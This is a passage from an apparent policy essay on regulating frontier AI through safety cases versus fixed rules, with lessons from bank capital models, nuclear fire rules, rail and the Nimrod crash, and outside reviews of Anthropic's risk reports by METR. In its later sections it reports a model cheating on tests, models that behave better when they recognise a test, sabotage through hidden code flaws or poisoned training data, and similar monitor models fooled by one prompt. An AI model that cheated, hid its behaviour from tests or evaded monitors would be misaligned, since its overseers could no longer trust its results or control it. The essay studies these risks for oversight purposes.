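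A provider that doesn't sign the code must report to the AI Office on how it intends to comply. According to *The EU Is Asking for Feedback on Frontier AI Regulation*, the Commission's draft of April 2025 suggested that such a provider should expect closer scrutiny, while signatories could expect fewer demands for information and perhaps lower fines. The draft also suggested that the provider could submit a gap analysis, which compares its own measures with those in the code. The code therefore becomes the benchmark even for companies that reject it, just as Australia's exit distances are the benchmark for buildings that depart from them.

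This arrangement gives companies little reason to argue, because the code of practice is already flexible and the alternative brings more work and more attention from officials. The Commission reports that most of the relevant providers have signed the code. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not, which left it with the alternative. Unlike a building code, the Act also has no strict default set of safeguards that takes effect if the Commission finds a provider's alternative inadequate, so officials have to decide what to demand.

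### Models similar to one already assessed

The code has a shortcut for models that closely resemble one that its provider has already fully assessed. For example, the company might use its large model to train a smaller, cheaper one to imitate it, a method known as distillation. Repeating the whole assessment would be wasteful if the small model can't do anything new.

The code's third draft called these "safely derived models", and the industry submission lists the conditions. The original model must have completed the full process and be on the market, with no unresolved safety flaws. The new model must not score higher than the original on any leading test of general capability, beyond a negligible margin of error. The developer must not intend the changes to increase the model's capabilities or weaken its safeguards, and must not foresee any new way for it to cause systemic harm. The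 final code uses the term "similarly safe or safer" models and, among other things, exempts them from evaluation by independent external evaluators.

The company again has to make an argument, but a shorter one, because it has to show only that the new model is no more dangerous than the old one. This is much easier than showing from scratch that a model is safe. The draft also requires the original model to have been through the full process. Otherwise, a developer could compare each model with the last one, and a series of negligible increases in risk could add up to a large one.

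The industry submission proposed relaxing the test so that a new model would need to match or fall below the original in only a majority of relevant categories. It suggested six categories, including autonomy and advanced software engineering. A model could therefore improve in those two, which would make it better at hacking, and still pass by staying level in the other four. The other conditions might still exclude it, but they depend more on the developer's own judgement, so the stricter test is worth keeping.

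### The exemption from high-risk status

Article 6(3) provides an exemption in a different part of the Act, which treats AI systems as high-risk if they are used for sensitive purposes such as hiring and education, regardless of compute. A provider can use the exemption if it concludes that its system poses no significant risk of harm because, for instance, the system performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a person to assess.

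A program that sorts job applications by language could qualify for an exemption from high-risk status. But a system that profiles people, such as one that ranks applicants by their personal qualities, always counts as high-risk.

The provider makes this decision itself, without anyone's approval, but it must document its reasoning before putting the system on the market and show it to the authorities if they ask. A provider that invokes Article 6(3) is therefore free of the high-risk duties unless an authority objects, whereas under Article 52 a provider that disputes the compute presumption must comply until the Commission agrees with it.

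Self-assessment makes sense when there are thousands of systems and a mistake would usually harm a limited number of people. It would be a poor choice for frontier models, because there are few enough for officials to check each one and a single mistake could be disastrous. Self-assessment also depends on officials finding the systems that have claimed the exemption, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed easing the requirement to register them. How well providers judge their own systems will remain unknown for some time, because the high-risk rules don't apply until 2 December 2027.

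## What banking, nuclear and rail regulation show about two routes

Bank supervisors already have evidence of how well companies judge their own risks when a low estimate saves them money. Since 2007, German banks have been able to use either a fixed formula or their own models to calculate how much capital they need. American nuclear plants have a similar choice for fire safety, as do European railways for changes to trains, track and signalling.

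### Banks that estimate their own risk

A bank's capital is its shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Regulators set a minimum, and most banks want it to be low so they can lend more with the same capital. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors, writes the international standards. Its 1988 agreement sorted assets into a few groups and gave each a fixed *risk weight*. Company loans had a weight of 100 percent, and a bank needed capital equal to 8 percent of the weighted amount. A €100 million loan therefore required €8 million of capital whether the borrower was financially sound or close to failure, so a bank could earn more on the same capital by lending to riskier companies.

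The next agreement, Basel II, kept this fixed route largely unchanged for company loans and added an argued one. A bank on the argued route estimates the probability that each borrower will default within a year, and a formula converts that into a risk weight. A probability of 0.38 percent gives a weight of 65 percent, so the bank must hold only €5.2 million of capital against the same loan.

A German bank had to convince its supervisor that each model was reliable, and show that it had already used the model for at least three years. Until the supervisor agreed, the loans it covered stayed on the strict standard weights. The bank also had to move nearly all its loans to the new approach, typically within five years, so it couldn't use models only where they were favourable. After that, it had to check its estimates against actual defaults every year. On paper, this is a careful two-route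 regime.

### What the German loan register showed

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) tested how well such regulation worked, using the German central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks in the sample chose models, but they held about half of the loans. Because supervisors approved models gradually, each of these banks had some loans under approved models and others still on the standard weights. The banks reported a default probability for both kinds of loan, but it affected capital requirements only for loans under approved models.

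Between 2008 and 2012, the banks predicted that 1.76 percent of the loans under approved models would default within a year, but 2.59 percent did. For the loans still on standard weights, the same banks predicted 2.62 percent, and 2.17 percent defaulted. They underestimated defaults only for the loans where a lower estimate reduced the capital they had to hold.

The two groups of loans might have had different borrowers, so Behn and colleagues also looked at companies that borrowed from two banks, only one of which had moved its loan to an approved model. A company's chance of default is the same whoever lends to it, but the banks' estimates of that chance were 22 to 29 percent lower under the approved models. The banks also charged more interest on loans under approved models, 8.8 percent on average against 7.9 percent, which is hard to explain if they believed those loans were safer.

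The bias was largest where the formula cut required capital most in response. In the quarter of loans that banks rated safest, they predicted that 0.06 percent would default, but 0.53 percent did. The table shows the effect on required capital, in billions of euros, for the part of the loans without collateral. The last column applies the old flat charge of 8 percent to the same loans.

| Banks' estimate of default | Loans | Capital from banks' estimates | Capital from actual defaults | Capital at a flat 8 percent |
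|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1 percent | 580 | 11 | 35 | 46 |
| 0.1 to 0.4 percent | 147 | 6 | 12 | 12 |
| 0.4 to 1.1 percent | 121 | 8 | 11 | 10 |
| Above 1.1 percent | 156 | 21 | 22 | 12 |
| All | 1,003 | 46 | 80 | 80 |

With accurate estimates, the banks would have needed about €35 billion more capital, an increase of 76 percent. The old flat charge would have produced almost exactly the right total. This match is partly luck, because defaults depend on the economy and banks would have made different loans under a flat charge. The flat charge would also have required about a third too much capital for the safest loans and little more than half of what was needed for the riskiest.

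The approved models were good at ranking borrowers by their risk of default, and slightly better at it than the unapproved ones, but they underestimated the overall level of risk. An AI safety case could have the same weakness. A developer may have good evidence that one set of safeguards is better than another and still be far too optimistic about how much risk is left.

### Why the supervisors missed it

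Behn and colleagues don't accuse the banks of fraud. When a loan moved to an approved model, its estimated probability of default didn't suddenly drop. A supervisor would have noticed such a drop. The bias was greater in loans that banks made after the reform than in those made just before it, possibly because loan officers had less reason to record bad news that only they knew, such as doubts about a company's managers.

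Banks could also have underestimated the risk without trying to cheat. If several banks compete to lend to a company, the one whose model gives the lowest estimate of risk can offer the best terms. Each bank then ends up with the borrowers whose risk its model most underestimates. Behn and colleagues can't rule this out, though the interest rates suggest that banks knew about the extra risk. An AI developer that trained several versions of a model and submitted the one with the best safety results could make the same mistake in good faith.

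Supervisors had hundreds of models to check, and many banks had more than 100 each. They examined the models one at a time and couldn't see the interest rates. Suppose a model covers 100 of the loans a bank rates safest. Even at the true default rate of 0.53 percent, there is a 59 percent chance that none will default in a given year, so the model will usually look fine. The error became obvious only when researchers combined hundreds of thousands of observations from 45 banks.

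More supervisors might have helped, but Behn and colleagues doubt that adding them, or having supervisors write the models, would solve the problem. Once a model determines how much capital a bank needs, the bank has a reason to change its behaviour in ways that make the model less accurate. The regime also favoured large banks, as critics of two-route regimes would expect. Only large banks could afford the models, and they increased their lending by about 9 percent relative to other banks.

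### A floor under the models

In 2017, the Basel Committee agreed on its main fix, which limits how much a bank can lower its capital requirement by using its own models. Under this *output floor*, a bank's total requirement can't fall below 72.5 percent of what the standard formula would give. If the formula gives €80 billion and the models give €46 billion, the bank needs €58 billion. If a single bank had held all the German loans in the table, the floor would have closed about a third of the gap. The Committee also raised the minimum default probability that a model may use.

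The floor works even if nobody finds out which models are wrong. But it also raises the capital requirement for a bank whose loans really are as safe as its models estimate, and a bank already at the floor can't lower its requirement by further reducing the risks its models measure.

By October 2025 the output floor was in effect in around 80 percent of the Basel Committee's 27 member jurisdictions (Basel Committee, 2025). *Basel III output floor set to bind 24% of banks* reports a projection, based on data from the end of 2021, that the floor would constrain almost a quarter of banks by 2028. American regulators have proposed to go further and replace the country's dual framework with a single approach, though banks could still use internal models for trading risks, according to *Basel III*, a guide by the consultancy Forvis Mazars.

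### Trading desks that can lose their models

Trading models are easier to check than lending models because their forecasts can be compared with results every day. The Basel Committee's newer standard for trading risk applies its tests to each *desk*, a group of traders with a common strategy, and a desk that fails goes back to the standard formula.

Each day the desk's model estimates a loss that the desk should exceed on only one day in 100. If the model is accurate, the desk would exceed that figure two or three times in a year of 250 trading days. If it does so more than 12 times, it fails. The desk's losses should exceed a second, lower figure on one day in 40, and the desk also fails if they do so more than 30 times in the year.

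A second test detects risks that the model leaves out. The bank compares the daily profits and losses calculated by its risk model with those from the more detailed systems it uses to value its trades. If they differ moderately, the desk can keep its model but needs extra capital, and if they differ too much, it goes back to the standard formula.

An AI regulator might want to copy two features of these tests. The consequence follows from the count, so nobody has to decide whether to give a failing model another chance. The consequence is also small enough to be credible, because one desk loses the use of its model while the rest of the bank carries on.

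They are generous, however. A desk that exceeded its one-in-100 loss four times as often as it should would do so on about ten days a year, and would usually pass the first count. They have also been little used so far. Britain, a major trading centre, planned to apply this part of the rules only from January 2028, a year after the rest of the package, according to Eurofi's *Divergent global implementation of Basel III* (2025).

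### Fire rules for nuclear plants

In 1975 a worker using a candle to look for air leaks set fire to cables at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, and the fire disabled much of the equipment that cooled one of the reactors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) later wrote detailed rules to keep a single fire from destroying both duplicate sets of the cables a plant needs to shut down safely. A plant can separate the two sets with a barrier that withstands fire for three hours. If it installs fire detectors and automatic fire suppression, it can instead use a one-hour barrier or keep the sets 20 feet apart with nothing combustible in between.

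Since 2004 a plant has been able to follow NFPA 805 instead, a standard from the National Fire Protection Association. It must then estimate how often a fire would damage the reactor's core. Suppose a fire starts in one electrical cabinet once in 1,000 years, with a 1 in 20 chance that nobody puts it out in time and a 1 in 10 chance that the surviving equipment then fails to cool the reactor. Multiplying these gives one damaged core in 200,000 years from that cabinet. Analysts do this for every important fire they can identify in the plant and add up the results.

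The plant then compares its risk with what it would be if the plant followed the prescriptive rules, so those rules are the benchmark, as in Australia's building code. The NRC's guideline allows the annual frequency of core damage to rise by up to 1 in 100,000.

By March 2009, the operators of 51 reactors had told the NRC that they intended to switch. Several withdrew, and the NRC then expected 46 to switch, a little under half of the country's reactors. The NRC's *List of NFPA 805 Plant Status'* (2017) shows 25 approvals covering 39 reactors by February 2017. Approval took between 24 and 55 months from application, with a median of about 32. Two of the remaining seven reactors hadn't yet applied.

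Preparing an application took time too. The NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Alternate Fire Protection Rule* gives plants up to three years to submit one. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body, complained to the NRC's chairman in 2013 that the process was "protracted, costly and unstable".

The letter appears in *Risk-Deformed Regulation*, an account by Gallucci (2018), a former NRC expert on fire risk. Gallucci describes where the time went but gives no dollar figure for the cost. An experienced reviewer could read a plant's supporting documents closely in about two weeks. The reviewer's questions then went to the plant, which had up to 120 days to answer some of them. Poor answers led to another round of questions.

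### What the analyses uncovered

Gallucci compiled the results for ten plants. Before the switch, their estimated frequency of core damage from fire ranged from once in about 3,300 years to once in about 650 years. With the promised changes, the estimates fell to between once in 22,000 years and once in 14,000 years. For nine of the ten, the earlier figure described a hypothetical version of the plant that followed the prescriptive rules. If the estimates were right, a plant could obey every rule about barriers and distances and still have several times the risk it would have after the switch.

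The plants' starting estimates were probably too high. A plant that wanted to show a large improvement had no reason to refine a pessimistic estimate of its starting point, so its incentive was the opposite of the one German banks had. The NRC didn't make the ten plants redo the calculation, but it required special precautions until they finished their improvements. A later plant reported an even higher figure, about once in 420 years.

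The improvements were real and included re-routed cables, early smoke detectors, better seals for the pumps that circulate cooling water, and a protected water supply (NRC, 2011). GAO, the congressional auditor, saw examples of such changes at two plants. A detailed argument about a particular building can therefore uncover dangers that general rules miss, which supports one of the main claims for safety cases.

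### Reviews that always ended in approval

Gallucci also describes how the reviews went wrong. He is a critic with a personal stake, since he lost several arguments inside the NRC and had left the programme by mid-2014. But his account is detailed enough to be useful.

One dispute concerned detectors that can sense overheating equipment before it catches fire. An industry report claimed that they greatly reduced risk. According to Gallucci, the NRC replaced the staff who were drafting a more cautious answer, and the new staff settled on a reduction by a factor of 50. In the electrical cabinet example, that would cut the risk from 1 in 200,000 a year to 1 in 10 million. The NRC's later tests suggested that the factor was roughly ten times too high, which would put the risk at about 1 in a million a year. One plant wanted the same credit for detectors in its control room, where people are always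 present. When the NRC refused, the plant dropped its promise to install them there.

Another industry method halved the estimated frequency of fires by giving more weight to data from the 1990s, when plants seemed to have had fewer fires. The industry's researchers later found the records from that decade were incomplete. Even so, Gallucci says, the NRC declined to withdraw the method.

He sums up the NRC's attitude as "Rejection is not an option". In October 2013 the NRC approved the switch at the Donald C. Cook plant with estimated risk increases of 1.7 and 1.9 in 100,000 a year at its two reactors, nearly double the guideline. It called the excess slight and didn't wait for a better analysis, which it expected to lower the numbers. It had also approved the Oconee plant in 2010, even though a draft review found the fire assessment not yet good enough for judging future changes. Oconee's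 operator had promised to build a protected water supply but missed the deadline. The NRC responded in 2013 by setting a legally binding schedule that ran until November 2016, and Oconee kept its approval throughout.

The strict default was also weakly enforced while plants prepared to switch. The NRC didn't penalise them for possible violations they found during that time, unless these were highly significant for safety. This is a sensible way to encourage honesty, but it reduces the pressure to finish switching. When the NRC considered extending the arrangement in 2008, Gallucci recommended refusing two plants that had made little progress, but the NRC extended it for all of them.

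Even Gallucci concludes that the plants are at least as safe as before. The NRC's list shows 25 approvals and no refusals, so the programme can't show what happens after a refusal. The NRC remains committed to the general approach, and in July 2026 it proposed making all reactor licensing more flexible and risk-informed.

### Three ways to accept a change to a railway

European railways have a finer-grained choice. Under the method that the European Commission (2013) adopted, a company planning a significant change identifies the hazards and can choose among three ways to deal with each one. Suppose a railway wants to install new door controls, and one hazard is that a door might open while the train is moving.

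- The company can follow a code of practice, which the European Union Agency for Railways' *Code of practice* defines as written rules that control specific hazards when correctly applied. A recognised standard for door locks would be an example.
- It can compare the new controls with a similar system that has already proved acceptably safe in use. The two must have similar functions and operate in similar conditions.
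- It can estimate the risk explicitly and show that it is low enough.

Only the explicit estimate normally requires a full argument from first principles. A company can limit that work to the unusual parts of its design and use standard solutions for the rest.

A 2015 amendment sets numerical criteria for technical systems. If a failure could lead directly to an accident that typically affects many people and causes multiple deaths, it should happen no more than once in a billion operating hours. If the accident would typically affect very few people but kill at least one, the limit is once in 10 million hours. A company that meets the relevant limit and the conditions on how it designs and uses the system doesn't have to reduce that risk further.

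Nobody can confirm the stricter figure by watching trains, because a fleet of 1,000 trains that each run 5,000 hours a year would have one such failure in 200 years. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the measured failure rates of the system's parts. Suppose two computers control the doors, each fails once in 100,000 hours, and the system stops the train safely within an hour of either failing. The danger is that the second computer fails during that hour. Either computer could fail first, so this happens at a rate of 2 × 1/100,000 × 1/100,000 per hour, or once in 5 billion hours, which meets the criterion.

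This works only if the computers fail independently. A programming error could make both open the doors at the same time, and failure rates for worn-out parts don't account for such errors. The European rules therefore require companies to control design errors through the quality of their development process.

An independent assessor checks how the company applied the method and writes a report. The company normally appoints the assessor, who must be accredited or officially recognised. The company can reject some of the assessor's conclusions but has to record its reasons. This is quicker than sending every change to a government office, though an assessor who depends on railway companies for work may be reluctant to upset them.

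The method also prevents a company from splitting a large change into small ones. When the European Commission's rules require a company to judge whether a change is significant, the company must count all safety-related changes to the same part of the railway since that part last went through the full process. The draft EU code of practice for AI had a similar safeguard for models derived from earlier ones.

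It is hard to tell how much the method has improved safety, because European rail travel was already very safe before 2013 and serious accidents are too rare for a simple before-and-after comparison.

### Where frontier AI differs

The three industries have very different evidence about failure, and so different chances of catching a bad argument.

| | Evidence about failures | Repeated use | Checks on predictions |
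|---|---|---|---|
| Bank lending | Many defaults every year | Thousands of similar loans | Yearly |
| Bank trading | Profits and losses every day | About 250 forecasts a year per desk | Daily |
| Nuclear fires | Records of small fires, very few severe accidents | One or two applications per plant | Parts of the calculation only |
| Railways | Failure rates of parts, records of accidents | The same parts and codes on many trains | Parts of the calculation only |
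| Frontier AI | Many minor failures, no catastrophe to learn from | A few dozen models a year, often with new abilities | Minor failures only |

AI most resembles the nuclear case, because the accidents that matter most are too rare for anyone to estimate their frequency by counting them. But a nuclear analyst can break a severe accident into steps and find data on most of them. Plants have decades of reports on how often cabinets catch fire, and laboratories can burn cables to measure how quickly a fire spreads. Researchers used this kind of evidence to find that fire detectors reduced risk less than had been assumed. Nobody has a comparable list of steps, with a measured probability for each, for an AI model that secretly works against its developer.

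AI also lacks independent parts. Railway engineers can multiply the failure rates of two computers because worn-out components rarely fail together. If a developer uses one AI model to monitor another with similar training, the same unusual prompt might fool both. If each misses 1 percent of attacks, multiplying the rates to get 1 in 10,000 would be a guess, because the share that both miss could be anything from zero to 1 percent.

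Comparison with a proven system is also less useful for frontier AI than for rail. A railway company can cite doors that have worked for years on other trains. A frontier model is valuable largely because it can do things earlier models couldn't, and the risks of those abilities are the least familiar. The comparison is more convincing for a smaller copy of an existing model.

AI reviews would also have to be much faster. A median review time of 32 months is tolerable for a reactor that will run for decades, but an AI model may be out of date within a year. A shorter review leaves less time for the second and third rounds of questions that exposed weak answers from nuclear plants. Bank supervisors had the advantage of approving a model once and then monitoring it for years.

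An AI regulator could still use the approach of the trading-desk tests for the parts of a safety case that contain checkable predictions. Suppose a developer argues that its monitoring catches 95 percent of attempts to get help with a cyberattack. Each quarter, auditors could secretly make 200 realistic attempts, of which the monitoring should catch about 190. If it caught fewer than 180, the developer could no longer rely on that argument and would have to apply the standard safeguards until it passed again. The result would be hard to dispute, and auditors would discover a failure before much harm occurred. But they can imitate only the attacks they know about, and a model that recognises a test might behave better than it would in a real attack.

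## How regulators can judge whether a safety argument is sound

Auditors can count how many attacks a monitoring system catches, but much of a safety case is reasoning that they can't evaluate by counting, so someone has to read the argument and judge whether it is sound.

British regulators publish what they look for in a safety case. In its Safety Assessment Principles (2014), the Office for Nuclear Regulation asks for one that is accurate, objective and demonstrably complete for its purpose. Operators must say where their case is cautious, where it is optimistic or uncertain, and how much any optimism or uncertainty matters. They must also set out what staff have to do to keep the plant safe, which inspectors can check on site. Britain's offshore rules require operators to show that they have identified every hazard that could cause a major accident, evaluated the risks, and arranged to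 control them.

These criteria describe a good safety case, but a reviewer also needs a way to test the argument. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) recommend Assurance 2.0, a method they developed after decades of work on critical systems. It aims for an argument so thorough that no credible new information would overturn it. Reviewers therefore search for *defeaters*, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence, or the step from evidence to claim. The developer can show that the doubt is mistaken, repair the argument, or record the doubt as unresolved so that the decision-maker can see it.

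### Checking a one-line argument

Suppose a developer gives its model 200 hacking exercises, and the model solves 24 of them, or 12 percent. The limit is 20 percent, so the developer concludes that the model is safe to release.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the score alone. At least four unstated claims would also have to be true:

- A model that solves fewer than 20 percent of the exercises can't give serious help with a real attack.
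- The exercises showed the best that this model can do.
- The model isn't dangerous in some other way, for example in biology.
- Customers will get the same model, with the same tools, that the testers had.

Each claim needs its own evidence, and this score provides no evidence about biology. The score is at least precise enough, because 24 successes in 200 exercises (12 percent) are compatible with a true success rate of about 8 to 17 percent, which is still below the limit. Three successes in 25 exercises would also give 12 percent, but the true rate could then be as high as 30 percent.

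A reviewer should pay particular attention to how often a dangerous model would pass the test. Suppose the reviewer initially thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the model is dangerous, and 95 percent of harmless models would pass by scoring below the limit. If 40 percent of dangerous models would also pass, perhaps because the testers prompted them badly, a pass lowers the chance of danger only to about 10 percent. If 2 percent of dangerous models would pass, it lowers the chance to about 0.5 percent. The developer reports the same score in both cases, so the reviewer has to find out how reliably the test catches dangerous models.

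The search for defeaters might begin with the test records. Suppose a tool the model needed was broken in 50 of the exercises, and the model failed all 50. Without them, its score rises to 16 percent on the remaining 150, which is still low enough to pass. If an outside team then gives the model better software and it solves 45 of those 150, its score is 30 percent and the safety argument fails.

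The reviewer must also compare the real system with the one the document describes. The company's records should show which version of the model the testers used and which version customers will get, because a late round of training could have changed what the model can do.

A regulator could still turn the 20 percent limit into a rule by establishing the four claims for a whole class of models. A developer that uses the limit without support for those claims has left out most of the argument.

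### How much doubt remains

Even a careful safety case leaves some doubt. Suppose it rests on ten claims and the reviewer is 95 percent sure of each. If the doubts are unrelated, the chance that all ten are true is about 60 percent, but if all ten depend on the same test, the chance could be close to 95 percent.

Researchers have proposed many formulas for combining such doubts. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed them in 2017 and showed that the formulas could produce implausible results. They also found little evidence that practising engineers could use them reliably. Rough numbers can still help a reviewer see which claim most needs more evidence, but a regulator shouldn't approve a model because a formula gives 99 percent confidence that it is safe.

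Bloomfield and Rushby stress that critical systems need orders of magnitude more confidence than everyday systems, and that engineers can't make everyday methods rigorous enough just by doing more of the same. They also want reviewers to consider how critical the decision is. Letting 100 vetted testers use a model for a month is reversible, so it needs less confidence than publishing the model's weights.

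### What went wrong with Nimrod

On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, concluded in an independent review published in 2009 that escaped fuel had most likely reached a very hot air duct. The danger came from the original design and later modifications, so it had existed for decades.

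BAE Systems prepared the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft for the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005. Haddon-Cave found that it was full of errors and missed the key dangers it should have identified. The people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the work as paperwork. BAE left 40 percent of the hazards "open" and 30 percent "unclassified", and did not make this clear to the ministry when it presented the task as finished. QinetiQ, the ministry's independent adviser, endorsed the work without reading BAE's reports.

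A reviewer could have found this problem without understanding fuel systems, just by checking whether every hazard in the file had a completed assessment. Although the case had an author, a customer and an independent adviser, none of them was really looking for a reason to reject it.

Judging a safety argument is hard even in civil aviation, where people take the work seriously. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft accident has resulted from a failure to verify that a system met its safety requirements. The failures arose earlier, when engineers didn't make sure that those requirements covered every hazard. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for instance, the designers hadn't properly dealt with the possible failure of a single sensor. Reviewers should therefore spend much of their time looking for what a safety case leaves out, which is harder than checking what it includes.

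### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that safety cases invite confirmation bias. Engineers asked to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and interpret ambiguous results in its favour. She wanted them to try to show that the system is unsafe instead. If 18 of 20 tests are reassuring and two have odd results, an engineer looking for hazards starts with the two odd results, which an engineer writing a safety case is tempted to explain away.

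Greenblatt makes a similar complaint about AI companies, but Leveson's is broader because even an honest engineer with no profit motive or other stake in the result can make the same mistake.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep the safety case but change its purpose. He proposed calling it a "risk case" and making it short, readable and produced mostly by the people who operate the aircraft. Clymer and colleagues suggested that AI regulators review a risk case alongside the safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* objects that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases, and that the Ministry of Defence considered the idea and rejected it. This is a useful correction to the history, but a weak argument against having a second team attack the first team's case.

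Assurance 2.0 offers another reply by making the search for defeaters, or reasons to doubt the argument, part of the method. This should help, though the people writing a safety case can still record the doubts they know how to answer and overlook the rest. The method works best if someone else can add doubts and the writers can't close them without that person's agreement.

Leveson's objection applies most strongly when a regulator sees only the developer's document. A reviewer who can read the raw test results, interview staff and run new tests isn't limited to the evidence the developer found persuasive.

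### Nobody has measured how accurate reviewers are

There seems to be no published experiment measuring how often trained reviewers correctly judge a mixture of sound and flawed safety cases. Practitioners' good opinion of safety cases doesn't establish this accuracy, and neither do accident investigations, which examine the cases that failed and not the many that nobody had reason to reopen. The acceptance rates in the earlier cost model, 80 percent for safe models and 30 percent for unsafe ones, are therefore assumptions, and a two-route regime depends on the gap between them.

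A regulator could start measuring fairly cheaply how often its reviewers miss flaws. It could plant two serious flaws in each of ten old safety cases and give them to reviewers along with ten unaltered ones. If the reviewers found 12 of the 20 flaws, the regulator would know that they miss about two in five of the flaws it knows how to plant. They would probably miss more of the unfamiliar flaws. The unaltered cases would show how often reviewers raise false alarms.

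### What changes when the system is an AI model

AI makes nearly every step of a review harder. Nobody can explain in detail how a model works. The developer of a general-purpose model also doesn't know what every customer will build with it, so there is no single setting in which to look for hazards. In 2024, Bloomfield and Rushby found that company and national safety frameworks mostly relied on weak methods, such as having testers attack the model and then adjusting the model itself, which they compared to a fox guarding a henhouse. In other industries, engineers who can't vouch for a component add a separate one to check or restrain it.

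*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, by engineers at York, criticises AI researchers for dividing safety cases into pieces, such as a separate "pretraining safety case". A reviewer of one piece may miss a danger that arises from how two stages interact. The paper also disputes a suggestion that arguments about a company's culture matter only for less capable systems. It argues that a careful organisation matters more when the system is powerful and nobody fully understands it. Haddon-Cave's review of the Nimrod crash supports this view, since much of its criticism concerned how organisations behaved.

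AI researchers have some real reviews to learn from. In 2026, METR published reviews of two of Anthropic's risk assessments for its model Claude Opus 4.6. The assessments were risk reports without the legal force of a safety case, but METR examined their arguments claim by claim.

### An outside review of sabotage risk

In the first assessment, Anthropic argued that there was a very low but not negligible risk of Opus 4.6 contributing to a catastrophe through sabotage, such as inserting hidden flaws in code or poisoning the training data of later models. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) graded each major claim on whether Anthropic had presented the evidence clearly, whether the reasoning supported the claim, and whether METR agreed with it. Grading these separately is good practice because a weak argument can have a true conclusion.

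METR received an unredacted copy of the report on 11 February and a draft of Anthropic's own internal review. It asked for more information on over two dozen points, and sent Anthropic a draft of its findings two weeks later. METR also judged whether Anthropic had good reasons for removing five passages from the public version, and mostly agreed that it did. In a pilot the year before, METR (2025) had also interviewed key employees.

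METR agreed with the overall conclusion but found significant problems in the reasoning. Anthropic had claimed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the company's tests. METR was uncertain, because a model may recognise that a test is artificial and behave better than usual. METR also knew of misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. In its own tests, for example, METR found 19 attempts in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for the previous model, though it hadn't checked the two models in the same way.

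Private access can reduce some of a reviewer's concerns and add others. For example, Anthropic told METR that an experiment on the model's ability to carry out harmful side tasks unnoticed was flawed and probably overstated that ability. METR became slightly less worried about the ability but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in the other experiments.

After Anthropic revised the report, METR withdrew two of its significant objections and six minor ones. In one of those two significant objections, METR had asked Anthropic to say more clearly which abilities a model would need for sabotage, preferably in a testable form. So the review improved the argument within three weeks. However, METR had settled some other points using private information that never appeared in the report, so outsiders have to take its word on those.

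### A survey that couldn't support its conclusion

The second review covers Anthropic's argument that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff, because the model did too well on its older tests for them to be very informative. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

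At first, three people answered that this was likely and two that it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR (2026) considered this a significant flaw in how Anthropic had presented the evidence. Anthropic was expected to correct it.

A deeper problem was that the survey's most reassuring answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent. If all 16 people had put the chance at 40 percent, the survey would have given the best possible result, and Anthropic would still have had no basis for calling the risk very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) recommends adding an option such as "below 1 percent".

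Anthropic's staff survey is a strong example of Leveson's point. It opened by telling staff that it was a main input on ruling out the threshold, and Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers suggested more risk. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on these people, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. METR also pointed out that ruling out full automation of AI research doesn't rule out the danger, because AI could greatly speed up the research without fully automating it, for instance if people chose the research direction and models did everything else.

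METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests and months of public use gave no sign that the model could automate a dangerous field of research. Without that outside evidence, it would probably have disagreed. A regulator should return such a case and ask the developer to add the better evidence. If it approved the model because the conclusion happened to be right, other developers would learn that a weak argument is good enough.

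Both reviews had an advantage that a regulator deciding on a release wouldn't have, because Opus 4.6 was already on the market. METR acknowledged that it would have been less confident in its conclusion on sabotage without weeks of public use free of major incidents. A reviewer deciding before release needs stronger evidence from other sources. The second review took about nine weeks from its official start to publication, which is quick by nuclear standards but long for a company waiting to launch a model.

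### When the real system is different

Neither review covered the chemical and biological weapons section of Anthropic's February report, and in August Anthropic disclosed a serious error in that section. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors rate the company's models. About 50,000 people had access, and many of the vendors that hired them did not screen well enough to stop even relatively unskilled attackers.

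A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the filters and the logging that would have revealed the problem, so nobody could discover it without going back to the raw conversations. Anthropic later had another model search them all, and staff read the 62 flagged conversations that had no obvious innocent source and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic still raised its February risk assessment from "very low" to "low", and said the discovery made it more likely that other unknown problems of the same kind existed.

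The February argument about filters left out the contractors' platforms, though its account of the product that ordinary customers used might have been flawless. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that complex systems often fail because engineers draw the system's boundary too narrowly and leave out the people and services around the equipment. A reviewer who works only from documents is unlikely to notice such an omission. An auditor could ask for a list of every way to access the model, choose some at random, and test each with a request that the filters should block. A single request on the contractors' platforms might have exposed the failure.

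### Levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, because how much an auditor can find depends on access. At the first level, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company, and its conclusions are mostly limited to a particular system. Current practice reaches this level at best, and the paper recommends it as the minimum for frontier AI. At the second level, the auditor sees more private information, takes less on trust and examines the whole company. The paper proposes this as a near-term goal for the leading companies. An auditor at the second level would have had a better chance of asking about the contractors' platforms.

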